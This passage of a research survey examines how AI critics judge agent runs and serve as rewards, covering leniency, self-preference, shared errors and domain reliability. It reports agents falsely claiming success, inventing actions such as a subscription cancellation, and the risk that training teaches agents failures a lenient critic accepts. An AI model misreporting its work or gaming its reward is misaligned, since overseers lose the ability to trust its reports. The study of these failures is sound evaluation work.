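The control supports Park and Choi's view that the stronger model failed on the main task because it had no access to the result. But the control task was also easier, since the critic had to check five listed requirements rather than predict how users would react. And the experiment was very small, with one agent model, one critic and three repetitions of six cycles for each evaluator. On the main task the critic accepted four of ten unhelpful changes and five of eight improvements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The size of the gap also depends on how Park and Choi designed the simulator. For example, it counted the removal of an email check as an improvement, while the critic objected, as a sensible website owner might, that this would increase unverified sign-ups.

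A larger study of written answers, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), found a similar effect. Three models looked for errors in text with and without the source material. On one collection of claims, their balanced accuracy was 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it. The models scored similarly even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In one example, a system had told a user that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A critic found nothing wrong with this cautious answer until it also received the sources, one of which gave a price range. These tests did not involve agents, but they show that access to the source can matter more than the choice of critic.

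### Separating missing evidence from ignored evidence

A critic that does badly with only the agent's final message may lack evidence, or its prompt may have told it to look at the wrong thing. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) varied the evidence and the prompt separately. A script produced correct runs of a simulated support desk that handles refunds, and Mohammadi then inserted one fault into each copy of these runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final message to the customer was identical to that of the correct run.

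The critic was Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024. The test compared how often it flagged a faulty run with how often it flagged the correct run that the faulty one came from. A difference of 0 means the critic couldn't tell them apart, and a difference of 1 means it always could. These results cover the 200 faults that did not change the final message.

| What the critic saw | Instruction | Difference in flag rates |
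|---|---|---|
| Request and final message | Judge the message | 0 |
| Request and final message | Check each step | about 0 |
| All steps | Judge the message | 0.69 |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 |

Without the steps, no instruction helped, because the faulty and correct runs looked the same to the critic. In an earlier run, the message-only critic flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Once the critic had the steps, the remaining gap between 0.69 and 1.00 came from the instruction, so a critic can miss available evidence because its prompt directs it elsewhere.

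The critic also ignored evidence of another fault, and neither prompt fixed this. Mohammadi added one of four invented claims to the final message of each of 50 otherwise correct runs. One message ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the record. The critic went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence. It caught one of the claims in all eight runs that contained it, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In most of the misses, its explanation discussed the final message, and in 11 it mentioned the invented claim and accepted it.

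In its best setup, the critic caught 257 of the 300 inserted faults, but it did much worse on an agent's own mistakes. When the same Qwen model acted as the support agent, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of its 60 runs. The model then reviewed those runs as the critic, with every step visible and an instruction to check each one, and caught only six of the 13. In the seven it missed, the agent had only looked up the order before sending the customer a reply that read as if the matter were settled.

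## Whether judging one's own work is the cause

The critic in that last test was reviewing runs by its own model, so its misses may simply reflect models' tendency to favour their own work. This explanation combines three separate effects.

- *Self-preference* is a tendency to rate text more highly because it resembles what the critic would have written.
- *Self-attribution* is a tendency to rate work more highly because it appears to be the critic's own.
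- *Shared errors* occur when the critic lacks the same knowledge as the agent, or misreads the same image, and so cannot see the mistake.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Switching to a different model as the critic should remove self-preference, and starting a fresh session should remove self-attribution, but neither helps with an error that most models make.

### Preference for one's own answers

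*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early results on self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and they linked this ability to a preference for that writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri then traced the preference to familiarity. Models score text higher when they assign it a high probability, as they do with their own output.

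Many early studies used tasks without a single right answer, such as summarising an article, so a strong model might prefer its own summaries simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this possibility by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with a separate reference judgment of their quality.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven open models from 2024 each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with the names hidden and each pair shown in both orders. Better models preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, that answer was correct 97% of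 the time.

This figure is limited evidence of good judgment, because a judge that always chose its own answer would also score well if its answers were usually right. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this preference.

Even the 86% is not a pure measure of self-preference. A model that got a problem wrong may repeat the mistake when it checks the solution, and would then accept the same wrong answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore adds a control. In simplified form, on questions the judge itself gets wrong,

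self-preference = P(judge votes for its own answer) − P(judge votes for another model's answer in its place).

With this control, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although those examples accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference. Self-preference is real, but many apparent cases of it may just be poor judging.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality in another way, using answers to medical questions. For each answer, it computes

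D = average rank from the other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it,

where rank 1 is best. A positive D means that a judge ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. They all rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out. But D can also be positive because of shared errors, since the other judges may mark down a mistake that the author's model cannot see.

Familiarity explains only part of judges' preference for their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures self-preference among outputs that a judge found about equally probable, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most probable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions. On the programming tasks, it was 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognised as their own.

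Not every model favours its own answers. On a set of difficult chat requests, *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference biases from +90% to −38%, where a negative figure means that a judge rated its own answers lower than other judges did.

### Two models and two sets of patches

All these studies concern answers to questions, and in many of them the judge chooses between two answers. A self-reward critic usually judges a single long run, with no other run to compare it to. Kaddour and colleagues tested a closer case, in which GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each reviewed patches by both models. The table shows the average chance of success the reviewers stated, in percent. The last row gives the success rates on the study's full set of 100 tasks.

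| Critic | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 72 |
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, so the gap in GPT's ratings is not good evidence of strong self-preference.

A simple model separates the two influences. Let q be the amount by which GPT's patches look better to any critic, and s the bonus that a critic gives its own work. If both critics have the same q and s, then

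q + s = 23 and q − s = 19,

so q is 21 points and s is only 2. The sample was small (25), so the true value of s could be quite different, and the two models may not favour themselves equally. Still, most of GPT's apparent self-preference disappears once Gemini's opinion of the same patches enters the comparison.

Both models overestimated how often their own and each other's patches succeeded. Compared with the success rates in the table, GPT's estimates were 39 points too high for its own patches and 29 points too high for Gemini's. Gemini's estimates were 50 points too high for its own patches and 56 points too high for GPT's. Self-preference cannot explain the largest error, because it came from Gemini judging another company's model.

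### Work that appears to be the critic's own

Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to rate the same action as more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier output. Merely telling the models who wrote the action has little effect.

Self-attribution matters for a critic that continues the agent's own conversation. A critic that receives the work for review in a fresh session should largely avoid the effect. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers worked in fresh sessions and were still far too confident, so self-attribution cannot explain their results either.

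Judging one's own work may have contributed to the leniency that Andrade and colleagues measured on web and desktop runs. Their prompt placed each screenshot in a user turn and each of the agent's commands in an assistant turn, where the critic's own output would normally appear. Leaving out the agent's written reasoning did not remove this cue.

A comparison with an older prompt suggests that the layout was not decisive. The older prompt listed all the commands in a single user turn, along with the last screenshot and advice for different kinds of task. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of successful web runs and 47% of failed ones, compared with 90% and 53% under the usual prompt. The critic became somewhat stricter, but its balanced accuracy stayed at about 68%. The two prompts differ in several ways, so this is not a clean test of self-attribution, but the leniency doesn't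 depend on the commands appearing as the critic's own.

### Leniency towards other models' runs

The critics in Andrade and colleagues' tests were lenient towards agents from other model families as well as their own, which suggests that self-preference isn't the main cause. If it were, they should have judged other models' runs fairly evenly. The critics also had little of the agent's writing to recognise. Apart from short commands, typed search terms and final answers, the record consisted of screenshots, which look much the same whichever model is clicking.

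Self-preference could still add some leniency. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 63% of GPT-4o's failed web runs but only 47% of its own, which at first sight suggests self-preference. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash provides a comparison as a second critic.

| Critic | TNR on GPT-4o's runs | TNR on Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42% | 28% | 14 points |

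Gemini 2.0 Flash showed almost the same gap, although it produced neither set of runs. Most of the gap is probably because Gemini 2.5 Flash was the stronger agent, succeeding 47% of the time against GPT-4o's 31%, and its failures were harder to spot.

Gemini 2.0 Flash belongs to the same family and might share a family preference, so critics from other companies provide a further check. Gemini 2.5 Flash's TNR was 16 points higher on UI-TARS-1.5's desktop runs than on its own web runs. For eight critics from other companies, the average difference between the same two sets was 15 points. If Gemini 2.5 Flash were especially lenient toward its own runs, its difference should have been clearly larger than theirs.

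The human-labelled test by Sun and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its agents came from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families, while 11 of its 27 critics came from other families (GPT, Doubao and Intern). Eight of these 11 were lenient, although they could not have been favouring their own family. Of the 16 critics from the agents' families, 15 were lenient. This higher share could reflect some self-preference, but the three strict critics from other families were all OpenAI models, so the difference could equally reflect how OpenAI trains its models.

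### Errors that critics share

Errors that models share are a better candidate for the cause than judging one's own work, because they can affect critics from any model family. In Sun and colleagues' test, critics from the same family agreed only slightly more than critics from different families (average kappa 0.731 versus 0.709).

Kappa counts right and wrong verdicts together, and two accurate critics agree mostly because both are right. The published rates nevertheless allow a rough estimate of how often they are wrong together. Take two critics with the TPR and TNR of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

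- Separately, they misjudge about 103 and 107 of the 1,019 runs.
- If their errors were independent, given whether the run succeeded, they would both be wrong on about 11 runs, and kappa would be about 0.63.
- A kappa of 0.71, which is typical of the top critics, means that they are both wrong on about 32 runs.

Each verdict is either success or failure, so two critics that are both wrong have given the same verdict. Both are wrong about three times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. When one critic is wrong, the other is also wrong in about 30% of cases.

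Some of these cases may be errors in the human labels, which would make two correct critics both look wrong. Others may be runs whose records would mislead almost any reader. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that the models learned to make the same mistakes from similar training data, but it does show that replacing a critic with an equally good one from another company leaves a substantial part of its errors in place.

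Kaddour and colleagues found more extreme agreement in forecasts made before the work began. If any estimate above 50% counts as a forecast of success, GPT, Gemini and Claude made the same forecast on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were correct. Three critics that always forecast success would agree every time, so this agreement is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it seems. When the critics had to search the finished patch for bugs, agreement fell to 44%, and 38% of the shared judgments were correct.

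These figures do not show whether a critic shares more errors with an agent that uses the same model than with one that uses a similar model from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues do not separately report critics' results on runs by their own model. Shared errors matter for self-reward because a model that cannot count the objects in an image as an agent will probably count them wrongly as a critic too.

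### Possible origins in training

If most untuned critics are lenient no matter who did the work, the cause may be how developers train language models in general. Researchers have suggested several origins for this leniency, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Andrade and colleagues suggest that preference training may teach a model to approve of what it is shown, because people often like agreement. They cite earlier research on sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this explanation themselves. A direct test would have the same model judge the same runs before and after preference training.

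The theory also has to explain strict critics such as GPT-5.2, which almost certainly had preference training yet rejected more than a quarter of the successful runs in Sun and colleagues' test. Preference training therefore doesn't always produce a lenient critic, though its effect may depend on which answers the raters rewarded. *Beyond the Surface* offers some evidence that a judge's post-training data is one factor in its self-preference, but that result concerns the judge's view of its own answers, not its leniency towards agents.

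Another possible origin is reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose a model solves a task with probability q and states a confidence of p. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is q, whatever the model says about its confidence. A confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. If the developer subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, the expected reward becomes

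q − [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²] = q² − (p − q)²,

which, for a given q, is highest when the model states its true chance of success.

The calculation shows why pass-or-fail training does not reward a model for stating accurate probabilities. A model that always said 10% would receive the same reward, so something else must explain why most of the errors are overestimates. The tests of overconfidence in agents also don't establish whether the lack of a penalty for inaccurate probabilities is a cause. That would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the penalty and one without. Hathidara's success in training a small agent with the Brier score shows that such a penalty can help, but not that its absence caused the overconfidence.

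The third suggestion is that critics know what a successful run requires but fail to use this knowledge when they judge. Andrade and colleagues tested this by asking a model to describe how people usually carry out that kind of task, then giving the description to the critic. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash judging web runs by the same model.

| What the critic used | TPR | TNR |
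|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 90% | 47% |
| Usual prompt and a web search tool | 92% | 44% |
| Its own description, written in the same answer as the verdict | 90% | 49% |
| Its own description, written before it saw the run | 84% | 71% |
| A description by the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82% | 69% |

Web search did not help, so a lack of general information was probably not the main problem. The critic's own description helped, but only if the critic wrote it before seeing the run. Andrade and colleagues report that a critic that has already seen the run tends to adapt the description to what the agent did. The description is then no longer an independent standard.

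The last row of the table concerns Flash-Lite, which as a critic rejected only 26% of the failed web runs, the lowest share of any model in the study. Yet its description of the task was almost as useful as the stronger model's, so even a very lenient critic can describe what success requires.

The description also made the critic stricter, since TPR fell six points. But TNR rose 24 points, so balanced accuracy improved from about 68% to 78%. Strictness alone would not explain that improvement.

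This experiment shows that the critic had some of the necessary knowledge and did not use it, but not how training produced the problem. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the problem begins in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from very large amounts of text. They cite research indicating that whether a model can retrieve a fact depends on how the training text presented it. They did not test their suggestion by changing a critic's pretraining.

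Unused knowledge also doesn't fully explain the leniency, because the improved critic still accepted 29% of the failed runs. Andrade and colleagues examined such cases and found that the critic often misread the screenshots. In one case, the agent miscounted the red keys in a picture and posted a comment in the wrong place, and the critic noticed neither mistake.

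## Why reliability differs between domains

Misread images hurt a critic's judgment more in some domains than in others. A model that judges phone tasks well may do little better than guessing on robot assembly, so a critic's performance in one domain poorly predicts its performance in another.

Several studies have used Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o as critics, which allows a rough comparison between domains. For robots, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) uses 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Thirteen critics received the instruction and a video or still images of each attempt, and judged whether it had succeeded. Eight of the critics were untuned, and the other five were fine-tuned to detect robot failures.

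The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The robot average leaves out one source that contains only failures.

| Runs | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 90.5 | – |
| Web tasks (Lù and colleagues) | – | 85 |
| Computer and phone tasks (Sun and colleagues) | 88 | 83 |
| Hard set from the same study | 65 | 54 |
| Robot attempts, average of 13 sources | 77 | 69 |
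| Robot assembly only | 60 | 54 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score of the 13 critics in the robot test, but none of the 13 scored above 60% on assembly. Newer models may do better, as GPT-6 Astra did in *AgentRoboCritic*, though it was tested on different recordings.

The studies used different prompts and gave the critics different parts of the record, so the domain alone does not explain the gaps in the table. The domains also differ in how often runs succeed, how long they last, how visible the result is, whether anyone checks the agent's claims, and how familiar the material is from training.

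### Differences that come from the test

A critic's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. In Wang and colleagues' phone runs, success rates ranged from 14% for Qwen2.5-VL on one benchmark to 89% for GPT-5-mini on another. Their most accurate GPT-5-mini critic accepted 95% of successful runs and rejected 86% of failed ones. With that accuracy, its acceptances would be right about half the time at a 14% success rate and 98% of the time at an 89% success rate.

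On the web, this effect occurs alongside a real difference between tasks. The table shows how GPT-4o judged Lù and colleagues' test runs from the agent's steps and a text outline of the final page. The TNR is calculated from the published precision, TPR and success rates. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Runs that succeeded | Precision | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena (short tasks in office software) | 58 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
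| WorkArena++ (longer tasks in the same software) | 15 | 63 | 56 | 94 |
| WebArena (copies of shops, forums and other sites) | 38 | 70 | 89 | 76 |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that depend on images) | 29 | 63 | 86 | 80 |
| AssistantBench (searches on live websites) | 7 | 78 | 88 | 98 |

Precision fell from 95% on the short office tasks to 63% on the longer WorkArena++ tasks, although the critic rejected failed runs equally well on both. Nearly all of that gap comes from the difference in success rates. If 58% of the WorkArena++ runs had succeeded, the critic's precision there would have been 93%.

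The fall in TPR is real, however. GPT-4o recognised nearly every success on the short office tasks but only 56% on the longer ones in WorkArena++, so it was strict there, whereas it was lenient on WebArena. The AssistantBench figures are weak evidence because only eight runs succeeded.

RoboFAC-7B, one of the fine-tuned robot critics, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so calling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. It identified all 30 failures but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 53%.

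How a study presents runs to the judge matters as much as some changes of domain. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models, and accuracy on the same phone runs ranged from 76% to 91%. GPT-5-mini had a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 86% with a method that supplied up to 48 screenshots, but 62% and 93% with one that supplied only the last screenshot and a list of its elements. The 13-point difference in balanced accuracy is about the same as Gemini 3 Flash's drop from phones to robots in the first table.

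Even the direction of a model's errors can change between domains. GPT-5-mini was lenient in Sun and colleagues' test, with a TPR of 94% and a TNR of 80%. On the phone runs, Wang and colleagues looked for cases that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such cases were wrong rejections. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 were wrong acceptances. Only 22 cases were common to both models.

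### How visible the result is

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that a critic's reliability depends more on the visual evidence needed for a verdict than on the robot or the task. In their account, critics do well when they only have to see which object moved and where, but badly when the result depends on physical contact, as when a peg stops just short of its hole or a gripper closes without holding anything.

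The scores for six of the sources, in percent, give an idea of the spread.

| Source and kind of attempt | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of 13 critics |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC: tasks with deliberate mistakes | 90 | 72 |
| PhAIL: moving items between bins | 89 | 61 |
| UR5-Fail: picking, placing and pushing on a table | 84 | 66 |
| ArmnetBench: stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | 71 | 60 |
| RH20T: 15 kinds of manipulation | 60 | 57 |
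| REASSEMBLE: assembling and dismantling parts | 60 | 52 |

Differences between robots probably don't explain the gap, because Gemini 3 Flash scored 89% on PhAIL and 60% on REASSEMBLE, and both use Franka arms. A critic guessing on only 124 assembly attempts would usually score between 41% and 59%, so even the best assembly result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The effect of the evidence is hard to separate from the effect of the task, because assembly is a kind of task as well as a source of contact-dependent failures. The team suggests that critics may also lack knowledge of the particular board in the recordings. It based this view mainly on reading through errors without a fixed protocol, mostly those of Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model whose reasoning the team could read. The team states that nothing in this part of the analysis has statistical support.

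RH20T doesn't quite fit the pattern either. It covers many everyday movements, yet Gemini 3 Flash did no better there than on assembly. RH20T's operators recorded robot faults in a separate category, which the benchmark counts as failures. Some of these faults may be hard to recognise from video, so a low score could be due as much to the labels as to the critic's ability to interpret video.

An experiment with cropped images gives better evidence. A model received four frames and the instruction, without the outcome, and marked the region that would show whether the attempt had worked. The critic then judged the attempt from images cropped to that region, but images from moving cameras stayed whole. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to arise by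 chance (p = 0.0015).

The gain was largest, at 11 points, on a simulated source where the decisive object was small and the camera showed a wide scene. On assembly, accuracy rose only from 57% to 59%. Cropping can remove distractions, but it can't show whether two parts are touching if the original image doesn't. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might settle such cases, but the critics received only images and the instruction.

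The critic also missed some failures that were visible. In one attempt, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success". In another attempt, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stayed empty in every later frame, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it.

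Critics have difficulty reading results from images in computer tasks as well as in robotics. Sun and colleagues' annotators labelled each failed computer run with one or more kinds of error. On the hard set, critics had the most trouble catching perception errors, such as misreading text on the screen, followed by action errors, such as clicking in the wrong place. They more often caught reasoning and planning errors, such as stopping too early or choosing the wrong steps. However, the categories overlap, and 86% of all failed runs had a planning error.

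Legible images also helped on phones. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini either 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution or 192 at one sixty-fourth, which cost about the same. Accuracy was 91.2% with the larger images and 86.6% with the smaller ones, even though the smaller ones showed far more of the run.

Poor visibility explains only some of the errors on phones. Among GPT-5-mini's 48 difficult cases, seven involved a change the screenshots did not show, such as a setting the agent had switched. In 12 others, the critic relied too much on the last screenshot and overlooked an earlier completion. Qwen2.5-VL's errors had different causes, which sharper screenshots would probably not fix. In 27 cases it ignored a condition in the task, such as choosing the nearest car park, and in another 27 it accepted partly finished work.

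### Long runs

Among the computer tasks in Sun and colleagues' hard set, Windows runs were the hardest for the critics to judge and phone runs were the easiest. Task length is an obvious explanation, since the critics received only the last five screenshots, and phone tasks often take about a dozen steps while desktop tasks can take a hundred.

But the platforms also differ in other ways. The Windows machines ran development tools, media editors and 3D software on screens with resolutions up to 4K. The phone runs came only from Gemini and Qwen agents. If the Claude and Kimi agents used on the other platforms failed in less obvious ways, their runs would be harder to judge on any platform.

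Sun and colleagues found a similar order for every critic they compared with the scripts of three existing benchmarks. The best critics agreed with the scripts on nearly 90% of phone runs in AndroidWorld, and their agreement on WebArena was within about six points of that. On desktop tasks in OSWorld, they agreed on only about three quarters of the runs.

Errors in the benchmarks' checking scripts may explain part of this gap, since AndroidWorld's checker is more accurate than those of some web benchmarks. But they cannot explain all of it, because phones were also the easiest platform in the hard set, which people labelled.

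On OSWorld, the critics' accuracy fell from 76% on runs of up to 16 steps to 57% on longer runs, partly because they accepted a larger share of the failed runs as successes. But when Andrade and colleagues tested other agents on the same benchmark, their critics caught failures in long runs far more often than in short ones.

The two results may be compatible if a run's length matters less than how it ends. Many of the long runs in Andrade and colleagues' test probably ended because the agent ran out of steps, which is easy to recognise as failure. A run is much harder to judge when a capable agent stops after 40 steps and reports success. Andrade and colleagues also supplied screenshots from the whole run, not just its end.

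Missing evidence from a long run can make a critic too strict as well as too lenient. On WorkArena++, GPT-4o had an outline of only the final page and rejected nearly half of the successful runs, possibly because that page did not show that all the earlier parts of the task were complete.

Critics can also fail on short recordings. The assembly recordings were excerpts of single actions, such as aligning, twisting or releasing a part, yet they were the hardest robot attempts to judge.

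### Whether someone else can check

Agents may make fewer false claims of success when another party can check the outcome. In the tau2-bench customer service data that Advani studied, false successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and about 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, which includes repairing faults on a device, the simulated customer can also act and check the state. If the agent wrongly says the problem is solved, the customer may therefore correct it before the conversation ends.

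Agents admitted failure or handed the case to a person in 79% of the failed telecom runs, compared with 38% in airline and 28% in retail. These figures describe agents' claims, not critics' verdicts, but the claims affect how hard it is for a critic to detect failures. A critic that simply believed the agent would catch at least 79% of the telecom failures but might catch fewer than a third of the retail ones.

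The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that an independent check reduces false success. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, and it had just 15 false successes. Its tasks, tools and rules also differed from those in the other two domains, and agents succeeded in 89% of its runs, compared with 78% in the other two. Agents may, for instance, have had more reason to transfer telecom customers to a person, which Advani counts as an honest failure.

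The labelling method could also undercount false successes in telecom, since it looks for completion phrases in the closing message, and some of those phrases fit refunds and bookings better than repairs. That can explain only part of the gap. Advani labelled 18% of the telecom failures ambiguous, and even if all of them were false successes, the telecom share would be about 21%, less than half the airline figure. A direct test would be to run the same agents on the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the result and once with one who cannot.

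Differences between agents are as large as those between domains. Across the three domains combined, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Comparing airline tasks with robot tasks is therefore of little use if different agents performed them.

The kind of action may matter as well. In AppWorld, where agents record whether they think they succeeded, they claimed success in 95% of their failures on Spotify tasks, compared with 65% on Amazon tasks. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires a concrete change, such as placing an order. But this share also fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest, so difficulty could explain some of the difference between the apps if the Amazon tasks were harder.

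An agent that has access to a check can still misjudge its success if it decides whether to use the check. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated household robot. The robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube on the shelves of a cupboard, or swap two objects. At the end, the agent reported whether it believed it had succeeded, and software compared the report with the state of the room.

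This setup removed most of the visual difficulty. A command returned a text list of nearby objects and their positions, so the agent did not have to interpret camera images. The commands for grasping and placing also reported when they failed. Even so, Shaji and colleagues found that agents hallucinated success, and that some refused to acknowledge and complete tasks given in sequence.

Poor visibility therefore cannot explain every false claim. The agent could have looked at the room again, but nothing required it to, whereas the telecom customer could check without the agent's cooperation. A false report could also affect later work, because the system stored each report in a memory that the agent could search when given a similar task.

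### Familiarity from training

A critic may also do better on material that resembles its training data. Web pages and phone screens are probably far more common in that data than close-up images of a peg entering a hole. This explanation is hard to test for untuned commercial models without access to their training data.

General training on robot tasks did not produce a clear advantage. HY-Embodied-0.5, a robotics model with about two billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 54% in the robot test. Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, a general model of similar size, scored 53%.

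Training specifically to detect failures had a narrower effect. Navasardyan and colleagues compared the five fine-tuned critics with the general models they were built from, using the same prompts and images. All five critics had lower average scores than their original models. The drops ranged from a fraction of a point to nine points, so some were too small to mean much.

The benefit of tuning can depend on the source, as it does for Guardian, the best of the five. Guardian scored 74% and 85% on two test sources that its developers had created, while its original model scored 58% and 56%. On the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 60% and the original model 64%. A developer who tested both models only on the first two sources would choose Guardian, even though it is the worse critic for most other robots and tasks in the collection.

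## What happens when the verdict becomes the reward

Tests on recorded runs, like those of the robot critics, measure a critic's error rates on a fixed set of attempts. In reinforcement learning, the agent changes in response to the verdicts, so the critic's error rates can change too. The harm from these errors depends on how much more often the critic accepts successes than failures, and on whether the agent can learn to produce failures that the critic accepts.

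### How much of the reward depends on success

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs. The critic gives a reward of 1 to each run it accepts and 0 to each run it rejects. It accepts successful runs at the rate TPR and failed runs at the rate 1 − TNR, so the expected reward is

E[r] = p · TPR + (1 − p) · (1 − TNR) = (1 − TNR) + p · (TPR + TNR − 1).

The term 1 − TNR is the average reward of an agent that never succeeds. The factor TPR + TNR − 1, called Youden's index (J), is how much the average reward rises if the agent goes from always failing to always succeeding. J is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a critic that accepts failures as often as successes.

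The table applies the formula to rates from the tests by Andrade and colleagues (web and desktop runs) and Sun and colleagues (human-labelled runs).

| Critic | Runs | Average reward if every run fails | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Human-labelled, all | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | Web and desktop | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Web and desktop | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | Human-labelled, hard set | 0.83 | 0.08 |
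| Qwen3-VL-235B | Human-labelled, hard set | 0.98 | 0.00 |

With GPT-4.1 Mini as the critic, an agent that doubles its success rate from 10% to 20% raises its average reward only from 0.64 to 0.67. On the hard set, Qwen3-VL-235B would give an agent almost the same reward for failing as for succeeding.

### One false acceptance among eight failures

A high reward for failure would do no harm if every failed run received it, because the usual training algorithms compare runs with one another. The most common of these is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works in four steps:

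1. The agent attempts the same task several times.
2. The critic gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat the others.

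Take a task that the agent attempts eight times and fails every time. With correct rewards, all eight values are 0 and equal the mean. Every advantage is 0, so the weights don't change. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Now suppose the critic wrongly accepts one of the eight. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The advantages are

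- accepted run: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65
- each of the other seven: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

The agent becomes more likely to repeat the accepted failure and less likely to repeat the other runs. A real success would also get 2.65 if it were the only accepted run in its group, so the algorithm cannot distinguish it from the accepted failure.

A wrong rejection on the same hard task has a milder effect. If one of the eight attempts had succeeded and the critic had rejected it, all the rewards would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the success. On an easy task, wrong rejections have the larger effect. If all eight attempts succeed and the critic rejects one, that run gets an advantage of −2.65.

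Even a strong critic would produce many such updates on tasks the agent cannot yet do. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 88.9% of the failed runs in the human-labelled test. If its errors were independent, it would reject all of a group of eight failed attempts only 39% of the time. In the other 61% of groups, it would accept at least one failure, and the weights would change as a result. Attempts at the same task often resemble one another, so the real share of groups that change the weights is probably lower than 61%.

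### Errors that average out

Whether these updates do lasting damage depends on which failures the critic accepts. If it accepts failures at random, one update favours one kind of failed run and the next favours another. Over many groups these effects largely cancel out, while real successes still receive higher rewards on average.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for GRPO. In their model, the average advantage of a successful run exceeds that of a failed one by

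J / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the expected reward from the formula above. If J is positive, the agent improves. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Random errors therefore slow learning without changing where it ends, provided that J stays positive and training continues long enough.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems while randomly flipping some of the test results. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. But even with a positive J, noisy rewards left the model with a lower score after a limited amount of training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model reached 20.8% with correct rewards but only 14.6% to 16.0% when J was 0.3.

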